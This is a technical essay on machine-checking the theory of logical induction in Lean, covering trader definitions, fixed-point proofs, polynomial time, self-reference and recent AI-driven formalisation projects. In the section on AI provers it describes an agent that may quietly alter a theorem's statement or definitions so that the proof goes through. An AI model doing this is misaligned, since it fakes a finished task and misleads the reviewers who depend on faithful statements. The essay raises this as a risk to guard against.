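In version B, an order must be a formula that one program can write and another can read. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), which describes turning a logic textbook into a Lean library, calls syntax stored as data "deep" and properties stated directly in Lean "shallow". The orders in version A are roughly shallow in this sense, because they are ordinary Lean functions. Version B needs deep orders and an evaluator that takes a formula and a list of prices and returns a number.

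It also needs number codes for sentences, formulas and price lists, a program that tests which truth values agree with D_n, and a computable list of traders. Finally, it needs the search for rational prices and a proof that this search always ends.

One can keep most of this separate from the theory of running time by first proving a general statement:

```
theorem version_B (D : ℕ → Finset Sentence) (T : ℕ → ℕ → Strategy)
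    (hD : Monotone D) (cD : Computable D) (cT : Computable₂ T) :
    ∃ P : ℕ → PriceList, Computable P ∧ ∀ k, ¬ Exploits (T k) P D
```

Here T takes a trader's number and a day and returns the formula for that trader's order on that day. A separate lemma, the only place where polynomial time appears, shows that some computable T lists every efficient trader.

The published proof that the search ends starts from an exact fixed point, but an approximate one is enough. Suppose an order covers k sentences, trades at most s shares of each (with s at least 1), and the price-adjusting map moves no price by more than η. If the trader buys φ, then either it buys at most η shares or the price is within η of $1, so its gain on φ is at most s·η. The same holds for sales, so the total gain is at most k·s·η, and choosing η = 2^−n/(k·s) keeps it within MarketMaker's bound. Some proofs of Brouwer's theorem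 find approximate fixed points on a finite grid and then take a limit, a step Version B should be able to skip.

A useful compromise between the two versions is to write LIA as an ordinary Lean function that takes D and the list of traders and returns fractions, using Brouwer's theorem to prove that the search ends. Lean can compile and run this function, but the fact that it can is not itself a theorem in Lean. Proving `Computable P` also requires showing that the function matches a formal model of computation, which is usually laborious and adds nothing to the economic argument.

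Writing the construction out this carefully exposes some small slips in the 2016 paper. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues define the support of an order as the sentences whose number of shares is not always zero, and say that a program can find this set by looking for the sentences that occur in the formula. But a sentence can occur there with a coefficient that is always zero, such as P_3(ψ) − P_3(ψ). The remedy is to use the list of sentences that occur, which may be larger than necessary but does no harm.

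Budgeter's test for plausible worlds also has two mistakes. As written, the test tries all truth values for the primes in D_n and compares the results only with the traded sentences that a candidate world marks as true. If the candidate marks φ as true and ¬¬φ as false, the test doesn't check ¬¬φ, so it can accept this impossible world. The test also omits any primes that occur in traded sentences but not in D_n. It should cover all the primes and all the traded sentences. The definition of `World` above rules out the first mistake.

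### Testing the definitions

Since a proof assistant cannot check that the definitions are the intended ones, it helps to try them on extreme cases.

If D becomes inconsistent, no plausible worlds remain, so the existence theorem is trivially true. The published proof still has a gap here, because Budgeter multiplies each order by the smallest of certain values over all plausible worlds, and an empty collection has no smallest value. Lean would accept the formula anyway, because its main mathematical library, Mathlib, defines the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the empty set of real numbers to be 0. Budgeter would then simply stop trading. That does no harm in this case, but similar conventions, such as Mathlib's definition of 1/0 as 0, can change a theorem without anyone noticing.

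A more serious mistake would be to allow too few traders. Suppose someone stores the number of shares as a non-negative real because Mathlib has a convenient type for those. Traders can then buy but not sell. A market that prices every sentence at $1, including contradictions, meets the criterion because nobody can profit by buying at $1. The existence theorem is still true and very easy to prove, but it no longer has anything to do with reasoning.

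Allowing too many traders is less dangerous than allowing too few, because the proof breaks. If the definition of an order omitted continuity, Brouwer's theorem would not apply, and version B would be false for Peano arithmetic because of sentences that refer to their own price. If the restriction on traders is too tight, the proof still goes through, so the mistake is easier to miss.

A few short test theorems would catch many of these errors:

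- If every sentence always costs $1, some trader exploits the market (for instance, by selling a share of "φ and not φ" every day).
- If "1+1=2" always costs 50 cents and D eventually lists it, some trader exploits the market.
- A trader that never trades exploits no market.
- If D becomes inconsistent, no trader exploits any market.

For version B, the traders in the first two tests should also be on the list of efficient traders.

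### Formulas with shared parts

The way a formalisation stores formulas can also restrict traders. In the notation of Garrabrant and colleagues, a formula that reuses an intermediate result looks like this:

v_1 := P_7(φ) + P_4(ψ)
v_2 := v_1·v_1

The most obvious Lean definition would instead store a formula as a tree, with a separate copy of each part wherever it occurs. The tree for v_2 would contain two copies of v_1, and if every line used the previous one twice, the tree would double in size with each line.

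This affects the lemma about return on investment. The combined trader in its proof multiplies the kth trader's orders by

β_k = 1 − Σ β_i·α_i,

where the sum covers the earlier traders whose investments are unsettled and α_i is the number of shares that trader i trades. Each factor refers to many earlier ones. If none of the first 49 investments has been settled, writing β_50 out as a tree takes 2^49 copies of the number 1, or about 560 trillion. With shared parts it takes 50 lines. (In this special case one can rearrange the formula into a short product, but there is no obvious way to do so when some investments have been settled and others have not.)

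An efficient trader doesn't have enough time to write out such a tree, so a formalisation that used trees might have a smaller class of efficient traders than the published one. The existence theorem would still hold, but the published proofs of several learning theorems would fail. Version B should store formulas as lists of lines, which computer scientists call circuits. Version A is unaffected because its orders are functions, regardless of how they are written down.

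### What the libraries contain

According to *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, Mathlib had about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in 2026. Brouwer's theorem, the only deep result that either version needs, was not in Mathlib when Lean's page *Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, part of a collection of formalisation problems, was last updated. The page lists proofs in the proof assistants Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and HOL Light, and notes that Lean proofs exist outside Mathlib. Lean's *Schauder fixed-point theorem*, from the same collection, mentions a pending request to add Brouwer's theorem to Mathlib.

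Isabelle's standard analysis library includes the theorem. According to Isabelle's *Brouwer Fixpoint*, Robert Himmelmann translated it from John Harrison's HOL Light version.

A proof in Lean can quickly go out of date. In the forum thread *Brouwer's theorem*, metakuntyyy (2024) asked about moving an existing proof from Lean 3 to Lean 4. The proof used homology, an algebraic way of detecting holes in shapes, and included about 10,000 lines copied from another project. It no longer worked with the latest Lean 3 library, and Mathlib had since rebuilt its algebra for homology. Experienced contributors recommended writing a new proof, using the old one as a guide.

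In *Formalization of Brouwer's Fixed point Theorem*, Lyu (2025) announced a Lean 4 proof that starts from a combinatorial theorem by Herbert Scarf and avoids homology. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* describes a complete proof along these lines. It uses finite grids on a simplex (the generalisation of a triangle) to obtain a fixed point, then extends the result to finite products of simplices. An interval is a simplex, so a cube of k prices is a product of k simplices, which is the case that a logical inductor needs. The grid argument may also give the approximate fixed points for version B.

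All three systems support computability well enough to start version B. Mathlib has a definition of computable functions, a universal program, and a proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs contains a universal Turing machine, and Rocq has a large library of undecidability proofs. Version B still needs its own codes for formulas and price lists.

The application to Peano arithmetic can use *Foundation*, a Lean 4 library on Reservoir that includes first-order logic, arithmetic and both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Version A doesn't need this library because it works for any set of prime sentences.

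Existing market models are of limited use here. Reservoir's *formal-mathfin* is a Lean library of mathematical finance that records 804 results, on topics from option pricing to automated market makers. It defines arbitrage on a probability space, and one of its main theorems is that certain markets have no arbitrage exactly when a suitable probability measure exists. Such a theorem takes the price process as given, whereas prices in a logical market must respond to the traders' orders. The relevant worlds in a logical market are also truth assignments with no probabilities attached, which D gradually rules out. A formalisation could probably reuse few of the library's theorems, but it could borrow the design of its contract language, which describes payoffs as data and lets different models price them.

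By the library's own count, 20 of its 804 results prove less than the textbook theorems they are named after, and 11 of those assume a structure that already includes the conclusion. A logical induction project could make the same mistake by including suitable prices in the definition of a "market maker", because the existence theorem would then assume the hardest step of its proof.

### What AI provers did with whole theories in 2026

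Before AI provers, a large formalisation could take a decade. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, a single statement whose proof took 11 years to formalise because people had to build all the supporting definitions and lemmas first. Logical induction has the same difficulty on a much smaller scale, since no library contains its basic definitions.

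AI systems now do this kind of work much faster. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mathematician, a Lean expert and an AI agent formalised a recent research paper on inequalities. They wrote more than 8,000 lines in under two weeks of intermittent work, and the agent introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own.

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30,000 AI agents formalised a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in a week. The agents produced 130,000 lines of code and 5,900 Lean declarations, and the paper estimates that this cost no more than a team of human experts would have.

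Later projects were far larger. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a system that worked directly from 1,037 pages of books and papers on finite groups. Between January and August it proved four major theorems in more than 994,000 lines of code. One was the Feit–Thompson theorem, which had taken 15 people six years to formalise. The system also found conflicting definitions and wrong indices in its sources.

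*A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines. The following month, *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики* (Самойлова, 2026) reported a formalisation of about 43.1 million lines by the company Axiom Math.

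The existence theorem is much smaller. The definition of the criterion and the construction of LIA take up about 16 pages of the 2016 paper, which would come to about 4,000 lines at the textbook's rate of at most 260 lines a page. This estimate is rough, since the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed about 100,000 lines per page, presumably because so much of the mathematics behind it also had to be formalised. Most of what version A depends on already exists in some library. Version B might take several times as long because of the codes and the computability proofs, but it still looks well within reach of current systems.

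People would still have to check the definitions. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* reports that experts spent about six person-months reviewing the AI's work, raised more than 600 issues and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. This may be the most relevant of these projects, because it also concerns the syntax and meaning of formal languages. *Paper2Lean* (2026), which formalises whole research papers, produced 494 Lean files totalling 110,910 lines, but people corrected the files by hand before their release.

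Human experts get formal statements wrong too. Min and colleagues cite a review that found mistakes in 118 of the 371 human-written formalisations in a widely used benchmark. Such mistakes can remain even when the proof has no gaps. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), on formalising a probability textbook, therefore treats successful compilation and faithfulness to the source as separate checks.

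AI provers add another risk because they may change a statement to make it provable. Liu and colleagues count it as a strength that their agent noticed false statements and revised them itself. This would help with the errors in Budgeter's test, but an agent stuck on Brouwer's theorem could also change the definition of a trader so that every market satisfies the criterion.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that AI-written Lean code is valuable evidence, but only after further tests, which in many cases nobody has yet carried out systematically. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Lean also had a bug this year that could have let it accept an invalid proof.

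Formalising quickly also causes problems if every project invents its own definitions. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. This is a reason for work on logical induction to use Mathlib's version of Brouwer's theorem, once there is one, instead of adding another private proof that stops working after a few updates.

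The definitions for version A are short enough for a person to check line by line. The finance library already uses a procedure for this on one of its theorems. One file states the theorem using only Mathlib, and another proves it from the rest of the library. A tool then confirms that the two statements match and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Several proof checkers must also accept the proof, which gives some protection against a bug in any one of them. A logical induction project could put its definitions, test theorems and version A in the first file, have a few people who know the 2016 paper review that file, and let an AI prover write the rest.

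## Machine-checking the learning and self-trust theorems

A machine-checked existence theorem would show that logical inductors exist, but not that they learn anything. Showing that they learn requires formalising the theorems on convergence, timely learning, calibration and self-trust. The proofs of these theorems describe traders, and a proof assistant has to check that each trader profits and is efficient enough to fall under the logical induction criterion. Some proofs also use mathematics that the existence theorem doesn't need.

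### What each theorem requires

The convergence theorem is the easiest to machine-check because its trader trades only one sentence, its order for day n takes 3n + 2 short lines, and the rest of the proof is arithmetic.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove limit coherence using four traders, one for each way the limiting prices could break the laws of probability. The proof also needs two outside facts. The first is the compactness of propositional logic, which implies that if φ is true in every world consistent with Γ, then φ follows from finitely many sentences in D, and so from some D_n. The second is that prices obeying these laws extend to a probability measure on the space of all worlds. A formalisation could prove that the limiting prices obey the laws and leave out the measure, since most of the later theorems don't use it.

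From provability induction onwards, the traders do some real computing, and their running time starts to matter.

| Theorem | Traders in the proof | Further background |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | One, with a short list of formulas | None |
| Limit coherence | Four, each with a built-in starting day | Compactness; a measure on the space of worlds |
| Non-dogmatism | One that buys again each time the price halves | Compactness |
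| Provability induction; pseudorandom frequencies | One that runs timed checks on D | Polynomial time |
| Preemptive learning; calibration; unbiasedness | An infinite family merged into one | Polynomial time; the lemma about return on investment |
| Closure under conditioning | A translation of any trader into another | Polynomial time |
| Domination of the universal semimeasure | An infinite family merged into one | Polynomial time; computable approximations to the semimeasure |
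| Introspection; expected later prices; self-trust | As for calibration | Representability of computable functions |
| Paradox resistance | As for introspection | Representability; the diagonal lemma |
| Consistency and halting | None beyond provability induction | Proofs and programs coded in arithmetic |
| No computable deadline for theorems | None beyond non-dogmatism | No program decides what Γ proves |

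The diagonal lemma lets a sentence refer to itself. Paradox resistance starts from sentences χ_n that are equivalent to "my price on day n is below p". Lean would accept a proof that assumed such sentences exist, but without the lemma to show that they do, the theorem might be vacuous.

### The trader for provability induction

Provability induction is a good worked example. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … be theorems that an efficient program lists, and suppose that the price of φ_n on day n is below 1 − ε infinitely often. The trader buys at such prices, holds at most one unsettled share at a time, and uses a time-limited check to see which of its purchases D has settled.

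Garrabrant and colleagues call this check MO, short for "maybe open". MO(φ, n) is 0 if, for some m ≤ n, a full check of φ against D_m finishes within n steps and finds that D_m settles φ. Otherwise it is 1. On day n the trader buys x_n shares of φ_n, where

β_n = 1 − Σ_{i<n} MO(φ_i, n)·x_i
x_n = β_n · Ind(P_n(φ_n)).

The indicator Ind is 1 at prices up to 1 − ε, falls linearly to 0 at 1 − ε/2, and stays there. With ε = 10%, the trader uses its whole allowance β_n at 90 cents or less, half of it at 92.5 cents, and none at 95 cents or more.

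A formal proof has to establish all of the following:

1. When MO is 0, D_n really does settle the sentence. MO never goes back from 0 to 1, and it eventually reaches 0 for every φ_i. The last part needs compactness.
2. β_n and x_n always lie between 0 and 1, so the trader never holds more than one share that MO still marks as open.
3. The order uses only the operations that traders are allowed.
4. A program can write the order in time polynomial in n.
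5. The total x_1 + … + x_n grows without limit.
6. In every world plausible on day n, the trader's net worth is at least (ε/2)·(x_1 + … + x_n) − 1.
7. Every day has at least one plausible world, because Γ is consistent.

The fifth fact is the least obvious. If the total were finite, the trader would buy less than half a share altogether after some day m. Once MO has marked all the purchases up to day m as settled, β_n stays above one half. The next time the price falls below 1 − ε, the trader therefore buys more than half a share, which is a contradiction. (In the 2016 paper this step ends by calling the total "bounded", where the argument shows the opposite. The slip is harmless to a reader, but Lean would reject it.)

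The sixth fact holds because D has settled all but at most one share in the trader's favour, and each share cost at most 1 − ε/2. Here too, D must be consistent, because an inconsistent D could settle a theorem as false.

The fourth fact takes most of the work, though the paper covers it in two sentences that begin "Observe that". The first says that MO runs in about n² steps, because it makes n checks of n steps each. This assumes that one program can run another for n steps, and keep count, with few extra steps. The second says that the trader can write its whole order in polynomial time. By day 100 it must write out β_1 to β_100, which takes 4,950 uses of MO and up to 25 million steps of checking. That is still polynomial, but proving this in a proof assistant requires a model of computation, a program in that model, a bound on every loop, and a proof that the program outputs the intended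 formula.

The definition is also easy to formalise wrongly. Complexity theorists usually measure running time against the length of the input. The number 1,000 has only ten digits in binary, so a trader with time polynomial in that length couldn't list its own past orders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore write n in unary, as n strokes. A formalisation that used a library's binary encoding by mistake would have a far weaker class of traders. The existence theorem could still be proved, but this proof would fail.

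### Polynomial time in the libraries

*Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (Senellart and Gnatenko, 2026) compares what the proof assistants offer. Lean's Mathlib defines polynomial-time functions but no complexity classes, and Lean's computer science library, CSLib, adds Turing machines with predicates for their running time. A separate Lean project, Complexitylib, defines 29 complexity classes and proves the time hierarchy theorem, which states that programs with enough extra time can solve more problems. The usual proof of that theorem runs other programs under a time limit, which MO and LIA's list of efficient traders also require.

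This support is recent. In February, *CSLib* (2026) mentioned only one known effort to formalise algorithmic complexity systematically in Lean. In April, *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) left a polynomial-time claim unformalised, saying that no Lean library had complexity bounds.

Isabelle and Rocq both have proofs of the Cook–Levin theorem, which states that any problem whose solutions are quick to check can be quickly converted into a question about whether a propositional formula can be true. The theorem is a useful comparison because proving it requires real running-time arguments. Senellart and Gnatenko count the lines the proof depends on as 43,946 in Isabelle, 19,658 in Rocq and 29,693 in Complexitylib, excluding the general libraries they use.

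The people who did this work found it laborious. One team verified a universal Turing machine in Rocq and concluded, after about 19,000 lines, that Turing machines are "inherently infeasible" for such proofs. The Rocq proof of the Cook–Levin theorem uses a small programming language instead, but its developers still found that analysing resource use added major overhead. These complaints predate AI provers, which should make long but routine proofs much less of an obstacle.

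Senellart and Gnatenko define each complexity class by the logical formulas that describe its problems, without using machines. Their proof of Cook–Levin takes only 6,262 lines, but their library doesn't define running time, so it can't express "finishes within n steps". The library might still work for defining traders. A day number in unary is an ordered set of n elements, and relations on that set could encode the trader's order for that day. A program could list such definitions without giving each one a step limit, because evaluating them always ends. But the library deals with yes-or-no problems, so somebody would have to extend it to programs that output formulas.

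A more direct option is to choose a convenient machine model. *One Unit Separates Polynomial Time from Undecidability in Term Coding* (2025) proves a polynomial bound in Lean for a program on a random-access machine, which can access any memory cell directly, but does not formalise the standard translation to Turing machines. A bound on such a machine would be enough here, since Garrabrant and colleagues don't tie their framework to any particular model of computation.

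### Replacing polynomial time with a list of properties

One can also take running time out of the learning theorems altogether. The proof of provability induction never uses the fact that the trader is polynomial-time, except to show that the criterion applies to it. A formal version could therefore cover any class of traders that has the properties the proof needs. The class must allow built-in constants, the sequence φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, …, orders that refer to the trader's own earlier orders, and a test with the properties of MO:

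```
structure SettledTest (D : ℕ → Set (Sentence α)) (φ : ℕ → Sentence α) where
  settled   : ℕ → ℕ → Bool    -- settled i n: the trader knows by day n
  sound     : settled i n → Settles (D n) (φ i)
  permanent : settled i m → m ≤ n → settled i n
  complete  : Settles (D m) (φ i) → ∃ n, settled i n
```

Calibration also requires that whenever a single program lists infinitely many traders, the class contains the trader that merges them. Theorems about a later day f(n) require that traders can detect that day when it arrives.

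Somebody still has to find a class with these properties. The primitive recursive functions seem the easiest choice. In programs for them, the number of times each loop repeats must be fixed before the loop starts. The class includes n², 2ⁿ and 2^(2ⁿ), but not the Ackermann function. Much of the groundwork already exists, because Carneiro (2018), in *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions*, made the primitive recursive functions one of the foundations of Mathlib's theory of computation.

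A program can list all the primitive recursive traders, and each one always halts. LIA can therefore use this list in place of the list of polynomial-time traders, which gives a computable market that no primitive recursive trader exploits. Every polynomial-time trader is primitive recursive, so this market is also a logical inductor in the original sense. Version B and the learning theorems could then be machine-checked for a real logical inductor while formalizing hardly any theory of polynomial time.

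However, the published theorems hold for every logical inductor, while these versions would hold only for markets that no trader in the larger class can exploit. Such markets must also be far slower. Over Peano arithmetic, the argument about χ_n now shows that no primitive recursive function can bound such a market's running time.

This makes timely learning less impressive, since the market has time to settle many sentences by brute force. For example, against polynomial-time traders, a price near 10% on day n may be the best one can expect for "the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7". A primitive recursive trader can compute the digit, so the price has to approach 0 or 1. The digits at positions given by the Ackermann function may still look random. Theorems that mention explicit time limits, such as unbiasedness from feedback, would need new statements.

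### Sentences about the market's own prices

The theorems on introspection and self-trust require sentences about prices, and Γ must prove each of these sentences if it is true and refute it if it is false. Peano arithmetic can supply such sentences only if a program computes the prices, so version A isn't enough.

Arithmetic has symbols for addition and multiplication but none for programs. A computation is a list of states, so the first task is to describe lists using numbers. The usual tools, which *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) also uses, are Gödel's β function and the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the pair (1522, 6) can stand for the list 3, 1, 2. Multiplying 6 by 1, 2 and 3 and adding 1 each time gives 7, 13 and 19. Dividing 1522 by these numbers leaves remainders of 3, 1 and 2. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that every finite list has such a pair,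 so a formula can express "there is a list of states that starts here, follows the program's rules and ends with output y".

The Lean library *Foundation* has most of what is needed. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) report that it contains the incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem and the diagonal lemma for arithmetic, all without unproved assumptions. They also prove that no program can decide what is provable in a consistent theory of this kind. The result on deadlines relies on this external fact.

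Isabelle and Rocq have had such proofs for longer, but those proofs do not fully serve this purpose. According to Saitou and Noguchi, Lawrence Paulson's Isabelle proof of the second incompleteness theorem uses finite sets instead of arithmetic, and Russell O'Connor's development assumes several facts that the second theorem needs. Löb's theorem is available in both systems.

Saitou and Noguchi's version of representability is slightly too weak for logical induction. For any set of numbers that a program can list, they give a formula that Γ proves for exactly the members of the set. If f is a computable function with f(3) = 5, applying their theorem to its input-output pairs ensures that Γ proves "f(3) = 5" and doesn't prove "f(3) = 6". It doesn't ensure that Γ refutes "f(3) = 6", so a market's price for a false statement about its own past prices might never converge to 0. The standard fix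 is to make the formula pick the output whose computation has the smallest code number. This should be a short addition with the tools already in the library.

The library's most useful result for paradoxical sentences is a diagonal lemma with parameters. It produces a single formula χ(y) that can refer to itself and to y. Let χ(y) express "on day y, the sentence you get by putting y into this formula costs less than 50 cents". Then χ_n is χ(n), which a program can write quickly. Applying the ordinary lemma separately for each n would also work, but would require another proof about running time.

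The library's formulas and proofs also need some translation. The library applies negation only to atomic formulas, so φ and ¬¬φ are the same formula, whereas a logical inductor prices them separately. The library also has its own proof rules. The easiest way to connect it to logical inductors is probably to let D list whole theorems of Peano arithmetic, which avoids rebuilding first-order logic from axioms and modus ponens.

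A formalisation can skip all this arithmetic at first by making statements about prices part of the language:

```
inductive Sentence (α : Type)
  | prime : α → Sentence α
  | below : ℕ → Sentence α → ℚ → Sentence α  -- "on day n, φ costs less than q"
  | not   : Sentence α → Sentence α
  | and   : Sentence α → Sentence α → Sentence α
```

Truth tables treat each `below` sentence as indivisible, and sometime after day n, D lists either the sentence or its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues allow for this kind of change, noting that the basic sentences could just as well describe the pixels of a webcam image.

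D now depends on the market's prices, without circularity, because LIA needs only D_n to set the prices for day n, and D can report those prices from day n + 1. The existence theorem must then be generalised slightly to let D be a rule that responds to earlier prices.

We no longer need the diagonal lemma to construct paradoxical sentences. We can instead add a new prime sentence c_n and have D list "c_n if and only if c_n costs less than 50 cents on day n". This is an ordinary finite sentence, and it can't make D inconsistent, because the truth of c_n depends on a price the market has already set by the time D reports it.

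The drawback of this shortcut is that the market no longer derives facts about itself from arithmetic, because D supplies them. The new sentences also can't express general claims, such as "φ will always cost more than 90 cents", and they have to write out the day number in full. This is manageable for 2ⁿ, which has about 0.3n digits, but no efficient program can write out 2^(2ⁿ), so the fastest-growing choices of f in the self-trust theorem would need further symbols.

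The best plan may be to prove introspection and self-trust for any supply of sentences that Γ settles in agreement with the prices. The new symbols provide one such supply immediately, and Peano arithmetic provides another once the work on representability is done. Saitou and Noguchi organised their proofs this way, first deriving the incompleteness theorems from a short list of abstract properties and then showing that arithmetic has them.

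### Which open questions are ready for a prover

Some open questions about logical induction are already precise enough to give to an AI prover, and convergence rates for particular families of sentences are a good place to start. For example, the trader that buys 1 − p shares at price p limits the errors on theorems that D has already listed. It also seems to work if D lists each theorem φ_n ten days late. At most ten of its purchases are then unsettled at a time, and it can lose at most 25 cents on each, so it is never down more than $2.50. Since its losses are limited, the market is still a logical inductor, and the squared errors again add up to at most 3.

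If D lists φ_n only on day 2n, the number of unsettled purchases keeps growing, so the trader has to shrink its orders. Suppose it buys (1 − p)/n shares. It is then never down more than 25 cents, and the argument gives

Σ_n (1 − P_n(φ_n))²/n ≤ 3.

This bound is very weak, since it allows an error of 10 cents every day until about day 10^130. Whether another logical inductor can do much better is a well-defined question. The trade-off between learning speed and running time is harder to formalise, because doing so also requires a model of computation with a clock.

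The relationship between the weak and universal criteria is nearly as ready. Demski hasn't published a definition of the weak criterion, but one of Diffractor's proposals takes only a few lines in the notation of version A:

```
def GrowsRich T P D :=
  BddBelow (worths T P D) ∧
  ∃ W, (∀ n, W ∈ plausible D n) ∧ Tendsto (worth T P W) atTop atTop
```

The last clause requires the trader's net worth in the world W to tend to infinity. Suppose a rule sets each day's prices using only what D has listed so far. If no trader in a suitable class can grow rich against the rule for any D, does it follow that none can exploit it for any D? That implication is one version of the theorem that Demski recalled from memory. It may be false as stated, in which case a counterexample would show which assumptions are missing.

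Tiling is an intermediate case. Demski and colleagues define policies, self-modifying actions and effective behaviour clearly enough for someone to formalise their four theorems. A proof assistant could then help to check whether any interesting agent satisfies all five assumptions of the main theorem at once, which the proofs don't address. If the assumptions contradicted each other, the theorem would be true but useless. The question people most want answered is whether an agent that relies on a logical inductor would keep its design. That question isn't ready to formalise, because nobody has settled what such an agent observes or which consistency conditions its prices should meet.

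Counterpossible reasoning and updatelessness still lack definitions. This calls for the division of labour that Miranda (2026) describes in *Asking the Right Question*, in which software checks the proof and people check that it proves the right statement. Miranda considers a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof.

Miranda's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement is far shorter than its proof. The statement of logical induction's self-trust theorem is harder to check. It fits on one line, but to know what it means, a reader must also check the definitions of markets, traders, efficiency, exploitation, expectations and deferral functions. Some projects in other areas have claimed more than they proved. Senellart and Gnatenko excluded several projects that advertised machine-checked complexity results from their comparison because the main theorems turned out to be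 unproved or empty.

Even a sound theorem can be interpreted as showing more than it proves. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* defines a structure made up of a set of sentences, a procedure for checking evidence and a limit on the size of the evidence. The Lean proof that no such structure captures arithmetic truth takes only three lines because Gödel's theorem is already in the library. The paper also equates this structure with the definition of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Lean cannot confirm that this is correct, and the paper itself describes it as a claim about what a definition means.

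A definition of counterpossible reasoning would face the same difficulty. *counterfactual induction algorithm sketch fixpoint proof* outlines a market that prices each sentence separately under each assumption, subject to four axioms. Lean could check that suitable prices exist, but not that they are good answers to "what if this false statement were true?"

Examples can at least rule out bad definitions. Garrabrant and colleagues recall that in 1993 a mathematician would have said that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, there would be an elliptic curve that is not modular. After the proof in 1994, ordinary logic also allows the answer that 1 would equal 2. A good definition should keep giving answers like the first after D has listed the theorem. A definition of a thin prior could be tested in a similar way. After someone has computed a distant digit of π without giving the result to the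 prior, the prior should still assign a reasonable probability to the digit being even and to it being odd.
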